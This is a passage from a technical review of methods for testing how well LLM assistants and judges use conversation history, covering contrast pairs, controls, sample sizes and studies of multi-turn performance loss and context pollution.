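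Both of those studies tested models that answered questions, but judges seem less easily distracted. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) finds that irrelevant context hardly affected most judges' performance. Kumar and colleagues placed the right source among up to ten irrelevant documents, which reduced the share of errors the judge found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the right source with a wrong one did more harm, raising false alarms from 7.5 to 20.9 per correct answer. The risk of distraction is therefore a better reason to choose a judge's context carefully than to withhold it.

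### When the floor is small enough to ignore

The error floor matters little if it is small compared with both the judge's other errors and the difference the evaluator wants to detect. A 2% floor is minor when a judge already errs on 15% of replies and the evaluator only wants to know whether an assistant is broadly good. But if two assistants score a point or two apart, the same floor is a serious problem, because a difference in how well they use context could account for the whole gap.

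A judge that sees only one turn may also have to fail a reply that is usually good, if wrongly passing it does enough harm. Suppose a reply deserves a pass in 97% of the conversations where it appears, but a wrong pass is 50 times as bad as a wrong fail. Passing the reply has an expected loss of 0.03 × 50 = 1.5, compared with 0.97 for failing it. The judge can't tell which 3% of the copies are bad, so it should fail them all.

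To estimate the floor directly, evaluators need several conversations with the same ending, each labelled in context. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that estimates from a limited number of labels per item tend to be too low. With one label per exchange, the estimated floor is always zero. If the true floor is 50%, the estimate averages 25% with two labels and 38% with ten. Ordinary logs may contain fewer than ten conversations that end in the same words.

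It is easier to find an upper limit on the best isolated judge's error rate, by having people label a random sample of final exchanges with and without the earlier turns. People who label without context are themselves isolated judges, so the best isolated judge errs no more often than they do. For the forum comments, context changed about 5% of labels, so the best isolated judge's error rate is at most about 5% if the labels given in context are right.

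## How to build test conversations where the context decides the answer

Ordinary logs seldom contain conversations with matching endings, so evaluators usually have to write contrast pairs themselves. The method draws on two older kinds of language test.

### Origins in contrast sets and rewritten questions

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, worried that models were doing well on tests by learning accidental patterns in them. In one widely used dataset, for example, the word "cat" almost never appears in items where one sentence implies another, so a model can rule out that answer whenever the word appears. Gardner and colleagues recommended that test creators edit items slightly so that the right answer changes. One item pairs a photograph of two similar dogs facing each other with a sentence that correctly describes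 them. Changing "dogs" to "cats" in the sentence makes it false.

A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every version right, and pair accuracy is the same measure for sets of two. On a reading test that involves arithmetic, a leading model of the time scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones, and got only 39% of the sets completely right. The edits had not simply made the questions harder, because when the researchers took four of the ten tests themselves, they scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. They also point out that a contrast set can show that a model lacks an ability but can't confirm that it has one, because nobody can write every possible edit.

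Writers of conversation tests edit the history, so they need to know what it contributes. For *Can You Unpack That?* (2019), Elgohary, Peskov and Boyd-Graber had online workers rewrite 40,527 questions from conversations about Wikipedia articles so that each made sense alone. "Did they have any children?" became "Did Anna Vissi and Nikos Karvelas have any children together?" Replacing the first pronoun with the topic's name came close to the workers' version for only about a third of the questions. A test writer can reverse the process by starting with a self-contained request and moving the deciding fact into an earlier turn.

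### Writing and checking a pair

Suppose a parent is ordering from a café's assistant, which has offered a milk-free almond macaroon and a nut-free cheese scone. The writer first chooses a final message that could have more than one right answer, such as "Which snack should I get her?" The message has to sound natural after every version of the earlier conversation without revealing the deciding fact. "Which one has no milk in it?" wouldn't work, because it reveals that the child needs to avoid milk and would sound odd after a conversation about a nut allergy.

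The writer then produces two histories. In one, the parent says "My daughter is six and she's allergic to nuts", so the assistant should recommend the scone. In the other, the daughter is allergic to milk, so it should recommend the macaroon. The writer has to change the allergy everywhere it appears. If the assistant replied "I'll keep nuts out of her order" in the first history, leaving that sentence in the second would contradict what the parent said.

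*TPBench* (2026) shows how much repetition matters in dialogues where the user updates a detail and later turns often repeat the new value. Deleting only the update lowered accuracy from 67% to 51% in one sample and from 80% to 39% in another. Deleting both the update and the turns that repeated the new value lowered accuracy to 7% and 2%.

Next, people who did not write the pair read each conversation in full and decide which replies would be right. They need a rule for judging replies that ask a question or tell the parent to check with the staff. If they disagree about a version, the writer should revise or drop the pair.

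The evaluator then gives a model only the final message and records its score, called the *last-turn-only baseline*. Both versions of the snack question now look identical, so the earlier limits of 50% on single conversations and 25% on pairs apply. A clearly higher score suggests a leak, such as a file name or a hidden instruction that differs between the versions.

The baseline is even more important for tests without identical endings, where a model may be able to guess the answer without using the context. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, had judge models choose the better of two replies, with and without a description of what the user wanted. On Preference Bench, an existing dataset, GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 85% of the time without the description and 86% with it, so the dataset is almost useless for measuring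 whether a model uses context. On new pairs in which changing the description reversed the right choice, the same model scored 50% without it and 90% with it.

Several recent benchmarks use similar checks to discard weak questions:

- *EvoArena* (2026) accepts a question only if a model fails it both with no information and with just a profile of the user. If the answer is too easy to guess, the options get a rewrite and the question has to pass both checks again.
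- *TrackMem* (2026) rejects a question if a judge accepts any of five stock answers that ignore the conversation. In an early version, this and other filters kept about a third of the candidates.
- *UTILMEM* (2026) removes relevant sessions in two steps, and keeps a question only if two judges agree that the answer got worse each time.
- *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (2026) discards questions that models can answer without context, then tests the finished set again with the history hidden.

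This kind of filtering can discard good questions because of lucky guesses. On a question with two options, a model guessing at random will be right half the time, so dropping every question it gets right on a single try would discard half the good ones. Dropping only those it gets right five times out of five would discard about 3%. But a model that always recommends the scone will still get the nut-allergy version right every time, so evaluators should filter whole pairs rather than single versions.

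Sirdeshmukh and colleagues took a riskier approach for *MultiChallenge* by selecting conversations that a model fails when it can see the history. This makes a test harder but also ties it to the weaknesses of particular models. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process for this reason.

### Controls for irrelevant changes and surface cues

An assistant that recommends different snacks in the two versions may be reacting to any change, rather than to the allergy. As a control, the writer changes an earlier detail that should make no difference, such as the daughter's age. In a harder control, the daughter is allergic to milk and the parent mentions a neighbour who is allergic to nuts. The macaroon is still the right choice, but an assistant that reacts to the word "nuts" will avoid it.

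As a control, *TPBench* deletes one irrelevant turn by the same speaker. Accuracy stayed at 67% and 80%, so shortening the conversation did not cause the loss seen when the update was deleted. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) keeps the final question and replaces the previous turn with an unrelated fact, an unrelated error or a related error. Comparing these versions helps show whether any extra text distracts a model or only a related error misleads it.

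People should check the controls too, since a detail that looks irrelevant may change the answer. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, set the right answer and the scoring criteria before adding 5 to more than 40 irrelevant turns to a conversation. They then check that the added turns neither change the answer nor reveal it. In one conversation about livestreaming, the right answer depends on the user being a seventh-grade student, so they reject any added turn that implies the user is an adult.

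The two histories should also match in length, tone and topic. If the parent sounded more worried about nuts than about milk, an assistant might become more cautious because of the tone. The two snack histories avoid this problem because they differ by only one word. *MIRAGE* (2026) pairs each of 100 answerable questions with an unanswerable one that has the same topic, cues and answer format but lacks the evidence. It also notes whether a model could guess an answer from general expectations, file names, templates or wording.

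### Using the same pair to test a judge

To test a judge, the writer adds the reply "I'd get her the almond macaroon" to both conversations. The reply should fail if the daughter is allergic to nuts and pass if she is allergic to milk. It also has to sound natural in both. "The macaroon has no milk in it" would sound odd to the parent of a child with a nut allergy, so a judge might fail it as irrelevant without detecting the danger.

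| What the parent said earlier | Right snack | Verdict on recommending the macaroon |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter, six, allergic to nuts | Scone | Fail |
| Daughter, six, allergic to milk | Macaroon | Pass |
| Daughter, seven, allergic to nuts | Scone | Fail |
| Daughter, six, allergic to milk; neighbour allergic to nuts | Macaroon | Pass |

The first two rows are the contrast pair, and the others are controls. The labellers now judge the reply itself, and the last-turn-only baseline shows the judge only the final exchange. A judge could still do well on many such pairs by giving a fail to any conversation in which someone's daughter is allergic to nuts. To prevent this, the writer can add a second pair in which the assistant recommends the scone, which reverses both verdicts.

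The same approach works for judges that compare two replies. In an example from Pitis and colleagues, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about nutrition and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, and one about the food industry is better for a student in a business competition. People checked 100 examples for each of two kinds of context and agreed with the intended choice 97% and 95% of the time.

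Changing the history may not change the right verdict. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test that reverses some of a user's earlier choices but keeps the new prompt and both candidate replies the same. The test includes an altered history only if every type of user who fits that history would prefer the other reply.

### Scoring the pairs

For each pair, a judge can get both verdicts right, get one right by giving the same verdict twice, or get both wrong by reversing them. Suppose judge A gets both right in 60 of 100 pairs and gives the same verdict twice in the other 40. Judge B gets both right in 70, gives the same verdict twice in 20 and gets both wrong in 10. Each judges 80% of the individual conversations correctly, but B has the higher pair accuracy. A's errors all come from failing to react to the context, whereas B reacts more often but sometimes misreads it. If A's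 40 repeated verdicts are all passes, A is also too lenient.

The controls show how much of this change in verdicts is noise. If B also changes its verdict in 15% of the controls, some of its correct changes are probably luck. Pitis and colleagues tested for the reverse problem, judges failing to respond to context, by telling judges to rate replies at random. This should have reduced their agreement with the original preferences to 50%. One judge, Prometheus-2, still agreed 88% of the time on Preference Bench, so it largely ignored the instruction.

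### Recording which earlier messages a reply needs

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from real conversations between ten people and an AI companion, an app for ongoing personal chat, to see how often users rely on context. The participants agreed to the release of 27,218 messages, covering up to 120 days per person. The paper treats each person's messages with the companion as one long conversation.

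For 1,533 of the users' messages, a mostly automated process identified what a good reply would need. First, a language model worked out what the user was referring to. The next step searched for earlier evidence and discarded anything the conversation did not support. A model then wrote a reference reply and listed the messages it had used.

In a random sample of 1,169 messages, only 3.4% needed anything from outside the current thread. Across all the messages that did, the furthest message they needed was a median of 2,157 messages back. Huang and colleagues found that only 36.4% of later messages are largely self-contained. The two findings are compatible because the 3.4% leaves out messages that depend only on the last few. The checks could remove a link to the distant past but not add one, so the true rate may be higher. The rate may also differ for other kinds of assistant, and two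 of the ten relationships supply 73% of the messages.

The researchers then had one model reply to each message with different selections of earlier text. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it matched the reference.

| Earlier text supplied | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.431 |
| Last three messages | 1.622 |
| Last ten messages | 1.625 |
| Ten messages from a keyword search | 1.426 |
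| The messages recorded as needed | 1.763 |

The keyword search did no better than supplying nothing. Replacing the last three messages with the recorded ones raised the average by 0.14 overall, and by 0.455 for the 167 messages whose reference reply drew on the distant past. Reporting only the overall average would hide most of the benefit for those messages.

The heading above the earlier text also seemed to matter. When the ten messages from the keyword search appeared under "retrieved memories", the model brought up the past in 61% of its replies to messages that needed nothing earlier, compared with 51% under "earlier messages from this chat". The gap was about 14 points for messages that did need the distant past. Behnam and colleagues also changed the order of the messages from best match first to oldest first, which could explain part of these differences, though they attribute them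 to the heading alone. An evaluator comparing histories should keep both the heading and the order the same.

The scores also depend on a judge model. In a blind review of 500 replies, the judge and a human reader agreed 91% of the time on whether a reply used earlier conversation, but only 77% of the time on the exact score for matching the reference. The judge's scores and the human reader's scores ranked the main conditions in the same order.

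### Telling a new topic from a continuation

An assistant also has to stop using context when the user changes the subject. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) tested this by joining the beginning of one existing conversation to the beginning of another. The first user message after the join counts as a new topic, and the others as continuations. At each user message after the first, a model had to answer, say whether the topic was new, and list the relevant earlier messages.

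When the conversation moves to a new topic, no earlier message is relevant, so the list should be empty. The *over-carry rate* is the share of new topics for which the model lists something anyway. The researchers used an F1 score to measure how well models recognised new topics. It combines the share of new topics found with the share of "new topic" labels that were right, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives results for four of the ten models, all now superseded, on questions about Wikipedia and on casual chat between people playing characters.

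| Model | F1, Wikipedia | Over-carry, Wikipedia | F1, chat | Over-carry, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.3% | 0.76 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.2% | 0.62 | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 45% | 0.81 | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 0.37 | 0.2% | 0.49 | 25% |

Recognising a new topic and disregarding messages about the old one are evidently different abilities. GPT-4o mini was the best of the ten models at recognising new topics in casual chat, yet it listed old messages as relevant every time. Most models were also worse at recognising topic changes that came later in a conversation.

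Adding a phrase such as "switching gears" improved every model's F1 score and raised o3's score on casual chat from 0.76 to 0.86. Such phrases are realistic, but a model can detect them without following the topic, so a test that always included them would overstate how well models follow the topic.

Sinha and colleagues took the labels from where they had joined conversations, and did not have people check them. Skipping the check is reasonable for a sudden change from one Wikipedia subject to another, but a casual remark from a new conversation might easily seem to continue the old one, so some of the apparent errors on chat may be defensible. They also did not grade the models' answers, so the results do not show how often carrying over old messages made a reply worse.

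The same material could produce contrast pairs. An evaluator could take a message from the middle of one conversation and make two test cases, placing it after the beginning of that conversation in the first and after the beginning of a different conversation in the second. The message would be a continuation in the first case and a new topic in the second, and people could confirm both labels.

### Where test conversations come from

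Each source of test conversations has different weaknesses.

| Source | Realism | Control | Privacy risk | Typical label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write them | Moderate | High | Low | Careless or ambiguous writing |
| A model writes them | Low to moderate | High | Low | Answers that the text does not support |
| A simulated user talks to the assistant | Moderate | Medium | Low | The conversation departs from the plan |
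| Real logs | High | Low | High | Unclear what the user wanted |

Work by human writers needs checking. Elgohary and colleagues rejected 19.9% of their writers' submissions, and 90% of a sample of 50 accepted questions made sense without the conversation.

The high agreement in Pitis and colleagues' study shows that model-written tests can be accurate, but an evaluator can't assume they are without a human check. An audit of a separate set of model-written questions for *RealCompanion* found that 51.3% had a faulty question, answer or citation. Many of the faults arose because a model had reworded the conversations after the questions were written, so a question might mention Tuesday when the message it cited had been changed to Wednesday. Repairing and replacing questions reduced the rate to 28.8%.

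A simulated user is a language model that plays the user and responds to what the assistant writes. In the setup that *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) builds on, the simulator chooses which piece of information to reveal next and rephrases it to fit the conversation, so two assistants may receive different messages. To keep the user's messages the same, an evaluator can replay a finished conversation and change only the assistant's earlier replies. Zheng and colleagues told their simulated users to write casually, usually in one to three sentences, and to vary their phrasing. These instructions probably make the messages sound more natural, but they aren't evidence that real users would write the same things.

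Real logs show what users do, but Ye and colleagues argue that failures in them are hard to reproduce and their causes hard to isolate. They used failures of a large Chinese chatbot only to identify six common types of mistake, such as forgetting a constraint or acting without authorisation, and then created new conversations with no real user content. In a later sample of 1,354 faulty conversations, 47.5% fitted one of the six types. Most of the rest had problems unrelated to earlier turns, such as made-up facts.

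Logs also carry the greatest risk to privacy. For *RealCompanion*, a model reworded every message and replaced names and other identifying details, but Behnam and colleagues acknowledge that the writing may still reveal who wrote it. For most evaluators, the best compromise is probably to use logs to find situations that matter, write new contrast pairs about them and have people label the pairs.

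### How many pairs a comparison needs

Suppose two assistants answer the same contrast pairs, and one gets 70% right and the other 60%. Only the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the assistants were equally good, each would get about half of these pairs right. *McNemar's test* calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

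With 50 pairs, the first assistant alone might succeed on ten and the second alone on five. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so the result is weak evidence. With 240 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 48 to 24, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, needs roughly

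*n* ≈ 8*d* / *δ*²

pairs, where *d* is the share that exactly one assistant gets right and *δ* is the difference in pair accuracy. In this example, *d* is 0.30 and *δ* is 0.10, so the evaluator needs about 240 pairs. Detecting a five-point difference with the same *d* takes about 960. If each assistant answered a separate set of pairs, detecting the ten-point difference would take about 350 pairs per assistant.

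These figures assume that the pairs are independent. The two conversations in a contrast pair count as one observation, and 20 copies of the snack pair with different names would add little more information than one. Behnam and colleagues faced a similar problem. Messages from one person tend to be alike, so they resampled whole participants rather than single messages when estimating the uncertainty in their comparisons.

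The same formula works for ordinary test items. *Hy-MultiTurn* has 209 tasks, with 34 or 35 for each type of mistake. If, on 30% of the tasks, exactly one of two models succeeds, a single run can reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points in their overall success rates. Within one type of mistake, the difference would have to be about 26 points. Ye and colleagues ran each model three times, which reduces the effect of random variation in its answers but does not make up for having few tasks. Their finding that different models lead on different types of mistake may therefore be partly due to chance.

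## What happens to assistants' answers when the history is removed or spread out

A contrast pair changes one detail of the history. Researchers have also tested larger changes, in which they delete the history, reveal the same information a piece at a time, or keep the user's messages and blank out the assistant's replies.

### The same last message with and without the history

Tannenbaum used 180 English conversations, half from a commercial collection and half from PRISM, a public research dataset. GPT-5.4 mini answered the last message in each conversation three times: with all the earlier turns, with no earlier turns, and with a summary of them in at most 160 words. A model wrote the summary without seeing the last message, so it could not pick out the details needed to answer it.

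GPT-5.5 then judged the answers, reading them in shuffled order along with the whole conversation. It was told to ignore differences in tone or detail and to count two answers as materially different only if the difference could change what the user does, for example if they recommend different products or only one respects the user's budget.

| Compared with the answer to the full conversation | Last message alone | Last message and summary |
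|---|---|---|
| Materially different, overall (95% interval) | 44.7% (33.8 to 56.1) | 30.8% (20.2 to 42.1) |
| Materially different, commercial | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| Materially different, PRISM | 35.4% | 28.0% |
| Drop in satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 4 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The history helped more often than it hurt. The answer based on the full conversation got a higher satisfaction score from the judge than the answer to the last message alone in 36.2% of conversations, and a lower one in 6.0%. Removing the history changed the recommendation or conclusion in 26.7% of conversations. In 14.4%, it changed whether the model answered, refused or asked a question, and in 10.6% it changed whether the answer kept to the user's limits.

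An unknown part of these percentages is due to chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an assistant asked twice for the best laptop in the same conversation may name two different ones. Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition and therefore did not measure how often answers to the same context differ. If they differed in 20% of conversations, for instance, removing the history would account for only about 25 of the 44.7 percentage points.

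The summary condition gives a rough limit on the role of chance. Chance affects both comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain the 13.9-point gap between them (95% interval 4.9 to 24.1). If two answers to the full conversation would differ no more often than a full-conversation answer and a summary-based one, chance accounts for at most 30.8 points and the missing history for at least 13.9. The drop in satisfaction is firmer evidence that the history matters, because chance should not favour either condition on average.

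The summary nearly closed the satisfaction gap, even though almost a third of the answers still differed materially. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, and some of the differing answers may be equally good. A summary might also preserve the budget and the need for Linux but lose the user's hesitation about one of the laptops.

Tannenbaum also sorted the conversations by visible signs that the last message depended on earlier ones, such as words that refer back. In the group with the fewest signs, 31.0% of answers changed when the model lost the history, but 24.6% also differed when the model had the summary. Chance could explain much of the 31.0%, so the result may not show that messages that look self-contained are unsafe to test alone.

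No person checked the judge's verdicts. When GPT-5.5 judged 48 of the conversations again with the answers in a different order, it repeated 91.7% of its verdicts on the main comparison, which shows consistency but not accuracy. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, an AI-search firm, and so may have a commercial interest in how people measure assistants' answers. Setting the design and analysis before generating any answers left less room to choose favourable results, but outsiders cannot examine the commercial conversations, which produced the most striking figure.

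The overall rate also depends on the mix of conversations. PRISM supplied 72% of the eligible conversations and has that weight in the overall rate, so a business whose users resemble the commercial group should expect a rate higher than the overall one. Tannenbaum excluded medical, legal, financial and self-harm conversations, where a missed detail could do the most damage.

Huang and colleagues tested four models on 350 real conversations of five to ten turns and varied how much of the history each model received. GPT-5 compared the replies with those based on the full history. Removing the whole history made replies clearly worse for all four models. But keeping only the previous turn, or keeping the user's messages with a one-sentence summary of each of the assistant's replies, gave comparable quality for three of the four. The definition of "comparable" was generous and allowed a gap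 of up to ten percentage points between the two confidence intervals. One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's verdicts on quality and agreed with 74.

These averages do not show that old turns are safe to discard. As in the *RealCompanion* study, an average can hide the few messages that depend on something said much earlier, such as a nut allergy mentioned six turns ago.

### The same information at once or over several turns

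People often work out what they want as they go, so an assistant may receive the details of a request over several messages. To isolate the effect of this, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split ordinary test questions into pieces and revealed them one at a time.

In one test question, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the assistant has to work out how long it will take until Jay has 60. The answer is five hours, because Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with Jay's sister, that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that the target is 60 and, finally, that 2 melt every 15 minutes. An assistant that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say three hours and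 then have to abandon that answer.

GPT-4o mini played the user. The conversation ended when the assistant gave the right answer or the pieces ran out. The assistant could therefore try several times in the split version, which should have made success more likely.

Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions for six kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. They ran 15 models ten times on each version. Scores averaged 39% lower on the split version than on the original. Newer models have since replaced all 15, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the method. The machine learning conference ICLR named the study one of its outstanding papers in 2026.

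The researchers used several control conditions to find out why scores fell. The table gives average scores out of 100 for two models on four of the tasks.

| Version | What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | All the pieces, listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split | One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
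| Recap | One piece per turn, then a message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The concatenated version uses the same reworded pieces as the split one, yet scores on it were close to those on the original, so rewording explains little of the loss. The recap's last message contains everything in the concatenated version, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap. Something in the preceding conversation must therefore have hurt its answers.

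Splitting a task across turns does not always make the answer worse. In a translation test, each turn supplied two more sentences of a German document, and the assistant translated everything so far. Neither of the two models tested did noticeably worse than when it received the whole document at once. New sentences add to a translation without changing much of what is already there, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the entire answer.

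Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, and both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable with only two pieces.

### Lost ability and lost reliability

An assistant's average score could fall because it can no longer do the task, or because it now does it only some of the time. Laban and colleagues distinguished these by running each instruction ten times. They defined *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is roughly the best the model can do, and *unreliability* as the distance between the good runs and the bad ones:

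unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

When the researchers split the instructions, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. They concluded that models do worse in conversation mostly because they become less reliable. On average, the best and worst runs of the same split instruction were about 50 points apart.

This conclusion partly follows from the definitions of aptitude and unreliability. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, so each run scores 0 or 100. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it then solves the split version in only five of ten runs, its 90th percentile is still 100 but its 10th percentile is 0, so the entire loss counts as unreliability. Aptitude would stay at 100 even if the model succeeded only twice. The figures show that models could often still solve the split problems,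 but their chance of success may have fallen by much more than the 16% loss of aptitude.

Reducing the randomness in the models' choice of words did not make their results on split instructions consistent. With the randomness setting at its minimum for both the assistant and the simulated user, GPT-4o's best and worst runs on split instructions were still about 30 points apart, compared with about 3 on the original instructions. A slight difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

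The simulated conversations are simpler than real ones because the user always reveals something new and supplies everything the assistant needs by the end. Laban and colleagues think real conversations may therefore go worse. Real conversations could also go better, since a person who read "three hours" might point out at once that the snowballs are melting.

Splitting can also change the task by accident. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) adapted the method to questions that require several linked facts. The model that split the questions sometimes gave away an intermediate answer or turned a clue into a direct question. For example, a user describing a television show should mention that its creator also voices a certain character, not ask who voices that character. So the researchers tightened the rules and checked every set of pieces by hand.

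### Results on newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy when the information arrives in pieces. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* repeated the comparison on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model lost across the six tasks.

| Model | Points lost when instructions were split |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
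| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

Grok 4.5 scored highest on the full instructions but did not have the smallest drop in score, so a model's results on single messages do not reliably predict how well it handles a conversation.

The newer study tested both GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna, so their losses can be compared fairly. GPT-4o lost 19 points and Luna lost 14, an improvement of under 6 points. In Laban and colleagues' original 2025 results, GPT-4o lost about 28 points across the same six tasks, presumably because the two studies ran and scored the models differently. Comparing Luna's 14 points with that 28 would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

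Laban's team has also tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. The article gives the new loss relative to the concatenated version, but the original 39% was relative to the full instruction. Scores were slightly lower on the concatenated version than on the full instruction, so the real improvement may be smaller than six percentage points.

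*Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way for models to train themselves to handle split instructions and applies it to five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The paper uses each original model's score on the concatenated version as the ceiling, because the concatenated and split versions contain the same information.

### When the earlier turns are unnecessary

When an instruction is split across turns, every piece may matter to the answer. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the last message makes complete sense alone but follows turns on a related topic. In one conversation, the user first asks about memorable game-winning plays in sport, then asks the assistant to describe the last seconds of a championship game as a commentator would.

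A judge model compared each model's reply to the full conversation with the same model's reply to the last message alone. If the earlier turns make no difference, each reply should win about half the time. A win rate below 50% for the full-conversation reply means the judge usually preferred the reply written without the earlier turns. Because both replies come from the same model, a generally stronger model has no advantage.

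GPT-5.2's replies in conversation won 47.6% of the time, and GPT-5 Chat's won 40.2%. Replies from Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model, won 53.2% of the time, while Olmo 3.1 32B's won only 34.0%. For most of the ten models tested, unnecessary history made the judge less likely to prefer the reply.

That may not always mean the reply was worse for the user. The judging instructions came from AlpacaEval, a test of replies to single messages, and the comparison did not correct for length. An assistant that has already explained something may sensibly give a shorter answer, which could lose to a longer one written from scratch.

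Graf and colleagues also added 10,000 conversations to the training data of a small Olmo model. The win rate of its replies in conversation rose from 30.1% to 41.9%. It rose almost as much, to 40.2%, when they cut the added conversations to a single turn, so most of the gain came from extra examples of chat rather than from practice with long conversations. Multi-turn training mattered more when the judge compared the model's replies with GPT-4's replies to single messages. In that comparison, the win rate rose from 10.0% to 16.9% with the shortened conversations and to 20.7% with the full ones.

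The earlier replies in these conversations came from GPT-4, so the test does not measure how models respond to their own mistakes. Substituting replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the win rates of the Olmo versions by at most two points.

### What the assistant's own earlier replies contribute

Researchers can separate the effects of the user's messages from those of the assistant's replies by keeping every user message and removing or replacing the replies. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* did this for 48 of Laban and colleagues' split maths problems.

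| Model | Solved with its own replies | Solved without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 6% | 35% |

The difference for Llama 4 Scout was not statistically significant. Across the three models, 34 problems were solved only without the model's earlier replies, and 5 only with them. When Mistral 7B failed, it tended to keep saying that it needed more information, as it had correctly said in earlier turns, even after the user had supplied everything.

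These are fairly old models and simple sums. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* covers newer models and more tasks, with much more mixed results. After each split conversation, the researchers replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user messages the same and had the model write its final reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised scores by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100.

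The average change is small, but some individual effects are large, and they go in both directions. Blanking the replies raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks that involve calling software tools but lowered them by 13.3 points on writing code. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average by 14.9 points, while the other four models gained. The tasks may differ because a half-finished program is useful to build on, whereas an early tool call based on guesswork is better removed, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

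On the pass-or-fail tasks, blanking the assistant's replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Routinely blanking them would therefore fix many conversations but spoil a smaller, still substantial number of others.

The benefit does not seem to come from giving the model less to read. In 264 conversations, the short replacements raised scores by 6.9 points, and scores rose by 6.8 points when the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply.

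They also looked for the individual replies that caused the drop in score. In 237 conversations where splitting had lowered the score, they blanked one reply at a time and had the model regenerate all its later replies. At least one of these edits helped in 63.7% of the conversations. Among the 157 conversations scored pass or fail, at least one edit turned a fail into a pass in 48.4%.

Chance could account for much of this. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six edits on each. If a failed conversation had a 10% chance of succeeding on any replay, six replays would produce at least one success 47% of the time, even if none of the edits had any effect. When the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs. Replaying the conversations without edits would show how many recover anyway.

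The replays also keep the user's messages fixed, but a real user who received only "Acknowledged" would be very unlikely to send the same messages. The results therefore show how earlier replies affect the model, but not how a whole conversation would unfold without those replies.

Huang and colleagues looked for the same problem in real conversations. They call it *context pollution* when something in an earlier reply wrongly shapes a later one. In one conversation, a user received code for dividing text into segments and later asked for a different test function. The model reworked its old code instead of writing the function when it had the full history, but wrote the function when its earlier replies were replaced with one-sentence summaries.

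A judge model found context pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%), across 39% of the conversations. The most common kind was continuing with an earlier approach after the user had asked for something else. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the judge found no pollution in the 96 affected replies they retested.

That result rules out length as the main cause, but it is less impressive than it looks. An assistant is very unlikely to repeat its own earlier mistake once a Wikipedia passage has replaced it. Some of the 96 replies might also have been free of errors on a second attempt with the original history.

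Huang and colleagues found that removing the assistant's replies from real conversations also made most models' answers somewhat worse, particularly when the user was following up on something the assistant had written. A user who writes "the second one is not working" about a list of references needs the assistant to see the list. The researchers trained a classifier to predict when the earlier replies would help, but its predictions were weak, with an F1 score of 0.61. Keeping the replies only when the classifier predicted they would help still preserved over 99% of the performance while using 87% as much text.

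### Whether the damage keeps growing

The split instructions take fewer than ten turns, but people and businesses also use assistants for much longer tasks. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* also tested three models, including GPT-4o mini, on 100-turn conversations in which the user reports changes and asks a question each time. For instance, the user might say that a warehouse has received 40 crates of a part and later ask how many it now holds.

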